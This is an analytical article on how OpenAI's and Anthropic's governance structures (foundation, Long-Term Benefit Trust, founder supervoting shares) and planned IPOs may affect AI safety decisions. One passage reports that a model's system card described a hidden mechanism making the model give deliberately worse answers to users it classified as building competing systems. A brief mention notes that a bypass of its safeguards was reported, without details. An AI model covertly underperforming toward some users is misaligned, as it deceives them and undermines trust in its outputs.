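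That is too optimistic as a general rule. Shareholders would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and they will rarely know that humanity is at risk. More likely, the guardian would see a 2% chance of disaster, shareholders would think the chance was close to zero, and test results wouldn't settle the matter. Shareholders could then sincerely think the guardian was being unreasonable and remove it.

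But protecting a guardian from removal by investors has not solved the problem either. OpenAI's directors had that legal protection in 2023 and still lost, because they had few allies among the staff, the investors or the public. A guardian probably needs some legal protection from shareholders and a way to persuade employees that it has good reasons to act. OpenAI's current structure gives its foundation the legal protection. Kolter and Christiano could help persuade employees, because researchers may take a warning more seriously from other researchers.

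### What an IPO would test

An IPO would test how much investors will pay for shares in a company when a nonprofit committee can order it to halt a release. Suppose OpenAI lists at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking, and halting a release cuts its value by 10%, or $125 billion. With a 24% stake, the foundation would lose $30 billion, and the other shareholders would lose $95 billion without having had a say in the decision.

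Buyers might accept this if they thought the committee would rarely act, which would be good for OpenAI's share price but not for its safeguards. If buyers demanded a large discount, OpenAI would have a reason to weaken the foundation's powers. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI then went back to the attorneys general to ask for changes to the 2025 agreement. Their response would help show how firm the safeguards are.

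Going public would also make a halt harder to carry out quietly. A delay to an important model could move the share price within minutes, and employees with listed shares would see how much money the committee's decision had cost them. But the prospectus would probably have to explain the committee's powers, some of which OpenAI has not published. Investors would then find it hard to complain about a veto disclosed before they bought shares.

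OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. It said it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its most recent target for listing is the first half of 2027.

Altman gave safety as his reason for ruling out an IPO in 2026. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused AI companies of moving irresponsibly fast, Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). Garfinkle wondered whether talking about future catastrophes was easier than talking about present concerns. Safety may have been part of the reason, but in August OpenAI's finance chief had already pointed to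 2027.

OpenAI's finances may limit how long it can wait to go public. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter. It was also on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 rather than the planned $25 billion, according to reports cited in *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The $45 billion is more than twice the $20 billion it is now trying to raise privately. The more OpenAI needs public investors' money, the harder it will be for the foundation to insist on terms those investors dislike.

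## Anthropic: a trust, founder control and public shareholders

OpenAI doesn't yet know what public investors will pay for shares in a company whose mission guardian can halt a release, but Anthropic's investors have already bought shares on partly similar terms. Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders can't outvote either group, so Anthropic's safety mission depends on the trustees, the co-founders and, if the two groups disagree, the staff.

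### Five classes of share

Class A is the stock that trades on Nasdaq. Each share has one vote and full economic rights. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million of these shares. Together, Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, however many exist. Anthropic warns buyers in its S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

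Class N has the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's issued shares, all of it Class N. Suppliers that hold this class have other leverage. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points to contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though he has no evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

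The trust holds the single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove four directors. The share has no economic rights, no vote on general matters and no expiry date.

Class F is also a single share. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. A majority of the seven members decides how to vote it, so any four control it, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who Anthropic acknowledges is "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member.

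The founders also vote their own Class A shares, about 1.68 billion of them and probably around a fifth of the class. These add 9 or 10 percentage points to the founders' share of the general vote, giving them nearly 60% if they all agree.

Class E stock goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights and carries votes on only a short list of matters. Before the offering, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, according to Rijo.

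Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until this year. The company was preparing the new class of supervoting shares to help protect its leaders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

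### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust, through Class T; one of the four needs an additional approval |
| Electing the other three directors | Class F and Class A holders together, so the founders' 50.1% is enough |
| Shareholder proposals and other general votes | Class F and Class A holders together |
| Ordinary charter amendments, such as giving up public benefit status | The board proposes, then Class F and Class A holders vote |
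| Certain specified protections | Employees also vote, through Class E |
| Choosing trustees | The existing trustees, by majority vote |
| Releasing or holding back a model | Management, under the board's supervision |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust's four sevenths of the board and the founders' 50.1% apply to different votes. It therefore makes no sense to add the two figures or compare their size. The trust could put one of its candidates on the board even if every founder and every public shareholder opposed that person, but it would have no vote on a shareholder proposal about executive pay.

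The additional approval matters because the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. Whoever gives the approval could keep the fourth seat empty by refusing the trust's candidates.

### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created Class T when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. According to its account of the trust, Anthropic wanted directors who would answer to someone other than investors when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. The trust's power over the board grew in stages. It has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, nine months before the public could buy shares.

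The trust has five seats, and four trustees filled them at the time of the offering:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a manager at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
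- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on national security. His appointment in October is the subject of Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Zinner does not describe any right for the committee to refuse their choice.

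The company must also notify the trust before taking certain steps. Under the charter in force in early October, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Advance notice gives the trustees time to raise the matter with the directors they elected, or to replace those directors.

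Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trustees exercise this check indirectly, by advising the company and choosing directors who share their views. The company says in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't order anyone to delay a model. The directors they choose have the same legal duty as the others to balance shareholders' interests with the mission.

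By early October the trust had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

### How the trust can be overruled or changed

Anthropic's lawyers never meant the trust to be permanent whatever it did. Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it in 2023:

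- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. That power arrived in February 2026, so on the 2023 terms this route has closed.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a "failsafe", and the required supermajority grew over time.

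Before the offering, stockholders acting alone reportedly needed 85% of the votes. Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, gives 75% for the period up to November 2025 and mentions an alternative path. These figures are consistent with the lawyers' account of a rising threshold, but they apply to a company whose founders had no special votes.

The Class F share would greatly change how an 85% rule worked. If the rule applied to today's general vote, the founders' 50.1% would leave

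85% − 50.1% = 34.9%

to find among Class A holders, who have 49.9% in total. About 70% of Class A would have to join the founders. Without the founders, the public would fall far short even if every other shareholder agreed. Investors could therefore no longer use the failsafe by themselves, although Morley and colleagues had presented it as a safeguard for stockholders. Fried and Reiter's argument that a guardian is safer when shareholders can dismiss it applies less well to Anthropic than it did before the IPO.

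Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees presumably give or refuse their consent through Class E. On this reading, public shareholders cannot decide the outcome.

Abolishing the trust would be a much bigger step than reversing one of its decisions. If the Class T share disappeared while the founders kept their shares, the general vote, which the founders control, would presumably elect the whole board. Anthropic says it planned for the loss of Class T to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those give a board wide discretion.

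### What Anthropic has published

Outsiders could not check most of this until recently. Four days before the S-1, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that its terms were undisclosed. Anthropic then filed the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, its charter and its bylaws as exhibits to the S-1.

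Anthropic's old charter mentioned a voting agreement that apparently included the trust, and loops worried that it might require the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Such agreements usually end when a company lists, so the old one may no longer matter.

A director deciding whether to delay a model might know that the delay would cost the company some of Google's funding, but outsiders can't tell how much because parts of the supplier contracts are redacted.

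The trust itself doesn't have to file public reports, according to loops. Shareholders can read the rules the trustees work under, but they may never learn which candidates the trustees rejected or what advice they gave the company.

### If the trust's directors hold back a model

Suppose Anthropic has a profitable new model, and the four directors elected by the trust think it is too dangerous to release. The three directors elected by the general vote, including the two Amodeis, disagree. The board votes four to three to hold the model back.

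The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them here, because it applies to shareholder votes, not board votes. Only the trust can remove any of the four directors. The founders could still get the outcome they want in several other ways.

They could reverse the result by changing one director's mind. As the company's senior managers, several of them also control much of the information the board receives about the model.

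They could also benefit from an empty seat. In early October one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei's casting vote would have been enough to release the model. The trust can therefore lose a dispute because it is slow to fill a seat, even when it has the legal power to win.

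Finally, they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. It's hard to predict how the employees would respond, because many own stock that would lose value if the company held back its best model, but some joined because they were worried about AI. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff backed the chief executive against the board. Those staff could only threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on some matters.

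The trust's directors would win if all four seats were filled, all four directors voted together, and the employees didn't side with the founders. They would also win four to three if the founders instead wanted to wait and the trust's directors wanted to release, because the rules favour the directors the trustees choose, regardless of which side is more cautious.

### If the founders can't agree

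If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of Class A holders. Suppose a fraction a of the Class A votes supports a candidate for one of the three general seats. The candidate's share of the whole vote is

49.9% × a + 50.1% × a = 100% × a

A candidate with 60% of the Class A vote gets 60% of the total, so the founders' special power has no effect on that question. Anthropic then works like a company with one vote per share, except that Amazon, Google and the other Class N holders can't vote.

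A yes-or-no vote among seven founders can't tie unless somebody abstains. But once one founder has left, the remaining six could split three to three. Three founders who expected to lose a vote among seven could also try to persuade one colleague to abstain, which would leave neither side with the four votes it needs.

The founders would still have some influence after a split, because they own roughly a fifth of Class A. If three of them supported a candidate and three opposed, their shares would roughly cancel out, and other shareholders would decide. These might include index funds, hedge funds and Anthropic's staff.

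If the founders split, public shareholders would have a say over at most three directors. The trust would keep its four directors, so public shareholders could embarrass the company or elect a critic but could not take control of the board. A split would also make it harder for the founders to overrule the trust, because they would have to agree among themselves before the employees' support could help them.

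### If fewer than three founders remain

Class F lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. One or two founders could still be running the company then, but their only votes would come from any Class A shares they still owned.

Public shareholders would then elect three of the seven directors, though not all at once. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. An investor who bought every Class A share might need up to three years to fill all three general seats, and would still have elected only a minority of the board.

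Many large American companies have abandoned staggered boards because staggering makes directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic seems to want a staggered board for that same reason, and because it slows a hostile takeover. The trust can remove the directors it elects, so staggered terms should limit the trust less than they limit public shareholders.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust would then control the board, but public shareholders could block ordinary charter amendments, which need a majority of the general vote. The trust's directors would need Class A holders' support to change the company's stated purpose or give up its public benefit status. At present the founders can supply that majority by themselves.

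The lapse may be decades away. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* points out that the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. Anthropic is therefore asking shareholders to trust successors whom nobody can name yet. The quality of the trustees will matter far more after the lapse than it does now. The line of trustees begins with choices being made now by four people who may have left long before then.

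### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the $83 offer price, that comes to

7 × 240 million × $83 × 80% ≈ $112 billion

Anthropic describes its founders' giving pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and any founder could change their mind.

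The pledge helps explain why the founders wanted Class F. With ordinary shares alone, they would have lost most of their votes by giving away 80% of their stock. Class F lets them give away nearly all of it and still control the general vote. Charities that receive stock don't necessarily vote it themselves. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities.

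The founders will have less to gain from a risky release if they keep their promise, but the promise does little to reduce that incentive until they give the shares away. Suppose that holding back a model cuts Anthropic's share price by 10%. At the offer price, a founder with 240 million shares would lose about $2 billion, while one who had already given away 80% of them would lose about $400 million. That is still a large loss, and a founder who cares about the causes the stock would fund may weigh the full $2 billion anyway.

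Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company once all staff awards and convertible notes are counted. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and more than $100 billion at the closing price on 3 December. According to Bilanz, Anthropic can use the fund to donate to nonprofits or support its mission in other ways.

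The fund's Class N shares carry no voting rights, so the fund can't help guard Anthropic's mission. At OpenAI, the foundation that guards the mission would also lose money by halting a valuable model. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they can weigh a delay without that conflict. But they also have no wealth of their own to pay for a large staff of experts or a long legal battle.

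### The case for the design

Anthropic's governance structure protects the company from its shareholders better than public benefit status alone could. A hedge fund that bought every share in the public offering could not elect a single director as long as the founders agreed. Managers who miss a quarterly revenue target because they spent longer on safety tests don't have to fear a shareholder revolt, though they may still worry about the share price.

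The design also separates the power to choose most of the board from the power to win a general vote. As a result, neither the trust nor the founders could normally end Anthropic's public benefit status alone, whether by mistake or because they changed their minds.

Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of it. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to control the Class F share. But the group of seven includes his sister and longtime colleagues, so its judgement is less independent than that of a group of strangers would be.

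Investors often accept unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the better returns, because founders of very promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, and their companies might have done well anyway. Ritter's figures also don't measure whether founders make safer decisions when investors can't remove them.

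### Objections

The founders may have too much influence over the people who are supposed to check them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. Nasdaq normally expects that committee to be independent, but Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to appoint her. A trustee who needs the founders' cooperation might avoid choosing a new trustee the founders dislike.

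It is reasonable to give the company notice of a new trustee. The company should be able to point out a conflict of interest or a security problem before the trustee takes office, and notice is much weaker than a veto. The trustees also have no shares for the founders to threaten. This is only partly reassuring, because trustees serve one-year terms and the founders may be able to overrule them with the employees' help.

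The trustees also have little experience in AI safety. Anthropic says the trust is meant to include this expertise, but none of the four current trustees built a career in the field. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". The safety researcher Paul Christiano is no longer a trustee.

Trustees don't have to judge models themselves, so general experience may be more useful than it sounds. Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis with incomplete information, and Stubbs is used to advising governments on technical risks. Narasimhan, who sits on the board, runs a company that has to prove its drugs are safe before selling them. But to choose directors who would stop a dangerous model, the trustees have to recognise people who understand the danger. Without an expert among them, they may depend on Anthropic's own staff for that judgement. The fifth trustee seat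 was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and a safety researcher would be an obvious choice.

A more basic weakness is that Anthropic's share structure doesn't commit it to any particular safety decision. The trust elects directors, who balance the mission against shareholders' interests. At OpenAI, by contrast, directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can halt a release. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy but can revise it.

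Defenders can answer that a fixed rule might become outdated. A charter written in 2023 could have required tests that are useless for the models of 2026, and the board might have wasted effort on them. This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into a charter, but a weaker one against rules about who may stop a release or what they may consider, since OpenAI has adopted both without specifying any test.

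Insulating a company from its shareholders also works against those who want more caution. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes had protected the company from these investors, who were asking for more safety. Anthropic's founders could reject similar proposals just as easily. They may well be more careful than Zuckerberg was, but public shareholders have no vote that could force them to be.

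## Whether pressure for returns changes decisions about safety

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares. Critics of the listing fear that a falling share price would make the founders less careful about safety, even though nobody could dismiss them for being careful.

### The argument against going public

The argument starts from a claim few people dispute, that safety sometimes reduces revenue. A model earns nothing during the weeks its developer spends testing it, and filters that block criminals also block some honest customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. Some safety work pays for itself, though, because a model that reliably does what people ask is both safer and easier to sell.

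It is uncertain whether investors will punish a company for bearing the cost of a safety precaution. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so they should welcome a precaution that prevents a bigger loss later. They have reason to object if the precaution mainly protects people who aren't shareholders. They may also object by mistake, because they can see the revenue a precaution delays but not the disaster it prevented.

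The argument also holds only if managers care about the share price even when their jobs are secure. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Around 80% said they would cut spending such as research and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay a new project. Most of these executives could lose their jobs over a bad year, so founders with a majority of the votes probably feel less pressure than the executives did.

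Directors often fail to protect people other than shareholders, even when the law allows them to. For *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita of Harvard about Anthropic's S-1. Tallarita, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel had examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity funds in states that let directors consider employees and communities. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), they reported that directors had negotiated large gains for shareholders, and often for executives, but very little for anyone else. Unlike Anthropic's directors, however, the directors in the study had not promised the public anything.

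All of this applies to any company with investors, so a listing makes things worse only if public shareholders press harder than the venture funds and technology companies that owned the developer before. Private investors can be forceful too, as OpenAI's were after the board dismissed Altman. The main difference is probably how quickly investors' views reach the company. A private developer learns what investors think of it at each funding round, while a listed one sees its share price react to news within minutes and has to report its results every quarter.

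### How the pressure works without votes

A developer that expects to sell more shares needs a high share price. Suppose it has to raise $50 billion. At $120 a share, it must issue 417 million new shares. If the price falls 20%, to $96, it must issue 521 million, or 25% more. In general, a fall of d multiplies the number of new shares by

1 / (1 − d)

and dilutes existing owners, including the founders, more heavily.

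Anthropic has enough money to ignore this pressure for a while. Its cash at the end of June and its proceeds from the November share sales total about $249 billion, before fees and spending since June, which is more than three times the compute commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027. The listing therefore gave Anthropic more freedom to accept a delay, at least for now. OpenAI has less freedom to do so because it is still trying to raise money.

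Staff paid in shares create a second kind of pressure. If an engineer holds stock awards worth $3 million, a 10% fall in the share price costs that engineer $300,000, and a rival can offer to make up the difference. Managers who fear losing researchers therefore have to watch the share price. But researchers may leave a company they consider reckless. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates gave them that reason. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic because they think it is pushing the industry toward models that build their own successors.

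If a delay makes lenders doubt that a developer can pay its debts, they can charge more for new loans. Each extra percentage point on $42 billion, the limit on Broadcom's chip notes, would cost $420 million a year, though the rate on those notes is already set at 9%. Google's right to make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue is more troublesome, because a long delay could reduce that funding just when Anthropic needed it. However, lenders also have a reason to like caution, because they earn the same interest however well a risky model sells but could lose their money if it caused a catastrophe.

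Customers can switch to a rival's model quickly, as Anthropic's slower third quarter suggests. Kreps, the Cornell professor, told ABC News that Anthropic and OpenAI might rethink their guardrails because of competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything. This competitive pressure would exist even if neither company sold shares to the public.

### Why a listing might not weaken safety

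Caution can help sales, especially to businesses. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, points out that Anthropic had the largest share of business spending on language models, according to surveys by venture investors. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the general public but gave about 200 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries access through Project Glasswing, a programme that let them use the model's hacking ability to secure their own software. This restricted release was earning Anthropic goodwill and probably some revenue.

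The essay also gives a good reason not to rely on this. Customers reward precautions they can see, such as a refusal to sell, but they can't see how carefully a developer trained its model. SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score in 2024 and again in 2025, and investors kept paying much higher prices for the company.

Disclosure may reveal model behaviour that customers can't detect themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The card described a hidden safeguard that would make the model give worse answers if it classified someone as using it to develop a competing frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised.

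Public criticism evidently changed Anthropic's behaviour very quickly. But the company was still private, so securities law had little to do with the change, and critics could object only because Anthropic had written the practice down. Listed companies must publish more about their finances and risks, but not necessarily about how they train their models.

The threat of lawsuits is similarly limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but thinks it can't ensure safety alone, because the incentives are misaligned. Anthropic itself has warned that a catastrophe might be uninsurable, which helps explain why liability isn't enough.

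Investors sometimes ask for more caution. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Amazon's chief executive went to the White House in June with a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells competing models, so its motives are hard to judge.

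The strongest objection to keeping developers private for the sake of safety is that private companies face just as much pressure from rivals. A developer that falls behind loses customers and staff whoever owns its shares, and a private one will also find it harder to raise its next funding round. If competition is the main pressure, keeping a developer private would do little to protect safety, and rules that apply to all developers would do much more.

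### Research on companies that went public

Comparing listed companies with private ones can be misleading, because companies choose when to list. For example, a company may go public just after its best invention, and its later work will then look worse whether or not the listing affected it. To avoid this problem, Shai Bernstein compared roughly 1,500 American companies that completed an IPO with more than 300 that filed for one and withdrew, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015).

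Companies that withdraw their plans to go public might be worse companies, so Bernstein used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw, but has little to do with the quality of its research. He could therefore compare similar companies, some of which had filed shortly before the market fell.

Going public did not change how many patents companies obtained. But other inventors cited these companies' new patents about 40% less than if the companies had stayed private, a sign that the work was less original. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying inventions.

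Safety research resembles the work that suffered, because it is uncertain and may not make money for years. Bernstein also found a smaller decline at companies where the chief executive chaired the board, which suggests that managers with secure jobs resist the pressure better. That is encouraging for Anthropic, whose founders control the general vote. But the founders can't use their votes to stop researchers from leaving once those researchers can sell their shares, and many of Anthropic's staff could sell from the first day of trading. Bernstein measured patents rather than safety, so the findings apply to safety research only by analogy.

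*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. Listed companies also responded less when good opportunities appeared, particularly in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. This fits the idea that managers cut investment to protect the next quarter's profit.

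Their findings apply less well to frontier AI developers. Most of the private companies had a few owners who often ran the business themselves, whereas Anthropic answered to venture funds and large technology companies long before it listed. Its $895.4 billion of compute commitments suggest that it is willing to invest. If a listing did make a developer invest less, the developer would buy fewer chips, which might slow the arrival of dangerous models.

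Studies of workplace injuries address the question more directly. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them easily. Managers at the companies that only just met forecasts had apparently saved money in ways that put workers at risk. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell substantially after private equity funds bought listed companies and took them off the exchange.

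Injuries are common enough for a company to count, and it pays for many of them through insurance and lost work. A developer has much less information about the risk of a catastrophe, so that risk may be easier to neglect. On the other hand, few of the managers in these studies controlled their company's votes. A listing probably adds some pressure and founder control probably removes part of it, but nobody has measured either effect at an AI developer. Anthropic has not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company.

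### How the scaling policy changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when investors valued it at about $4 billion. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original text said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. It has since made several important changes:

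- In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved it from "moderate" to "weak".
- In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry.
- By June 2026, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

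Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The essay treats the timing as evidence that the company's need for growth had made the promise impossible to keep. That may be right, but competition and the abilities of Anthropic's models grew along with its valuation, so the timing alone can't show which of these influenced the decision.

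Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, blamed competition. He told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, largely accepted this reasoning and noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards. But it warned that companies that had copied the policy might now weaken their own versions.

Pressure from rivals is hard to separate from pressure from investors, because falling behind a rival would also be an investor's biggest worry. Still, a company with no investors might fear that less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic dropped a voluntary promise when keeping it seemed likely to put the company at a disadvantage. It was not yet publicly listed, although its plan to list may have played a part, since it filed its draft S-1 less than four months later.

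In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run even though no promise required it to. Traders on a prediction market had put the chance that it would ever pause under its policy at around a third early on and about 2% by June. The delay may not count as such a pause, but it suggests that the company was still willing to wait after the obligation ended. The obligation still mattered because outsiders could have held Anthropic to it in a year when waiting was less convenient.

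### The Pentagon's terms and Google's weapons pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for foreign adversaries.

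Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, equal to about 1.2% of its revenue in the first half of the year. It told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. A federal judge blocked the government's measures in March, and the district court ruled in August that they were retaliation and violated the company's right to free speech. But a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September, as Nolan reported, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that, whatever the courts decide, customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

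Anthropic's leaders kept to their position after the government punished them for it, which is good evidence that they will sometimes put principle ahead of revenue. Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. In Mowshowitz's view, the company has sometimes made the right decision when it required a sacrifice, but at other times has chosen differently.

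The refusal is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure from shareholders. The company was private at the time, and its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion over the next three months, so the refusal cannot have put off many investors. It was also very public and may have attracted customers who wanted a supplier they could trust. A decision to train a model more slowly would earn less admiration. The dispute was also about what a customer could do with Claude, not whether Anthropic should build something more powerful.

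Google was already a listed company in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It decided not to renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed those pledges, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

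Google's shares were publicly traded and its founders held a majority of the votes both when it made the pledge and when it dropped it, so neither fact can explain the change. In the meantime, competition had become much fiercer, staff probably had less influence, and attitudes in Washington had changed. The case can't show whether a private Google would have kept the pledge, but it does show that neither founder control nor a promise to investors is a guarantee. ABC News notes that Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force.

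### Pacing alone or together

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that slowing AI development would have to involve the whole industry. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept independent evaluators inside the company on its own, but would do the rest only if its rivals did too. The company also claimed that it would lose to those rivals if its models didn't help to build their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reproduces an earlier statement in which Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider discussion the world lacked.

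Waiting for other companies to slow down is reasonable if the aim is to slow the whole field. It is also convenient, because a company can keep earning money while it waits. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in September that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned. He noted that Amodei was very worried about the pace of AI, but not enough to delay the IPO.

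On 30 November, 35 days after Anthropic published its S-1 and eleven days after its listing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. This was part of what Anthropic had seemed unwilling to do alone. The work was pushed back at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

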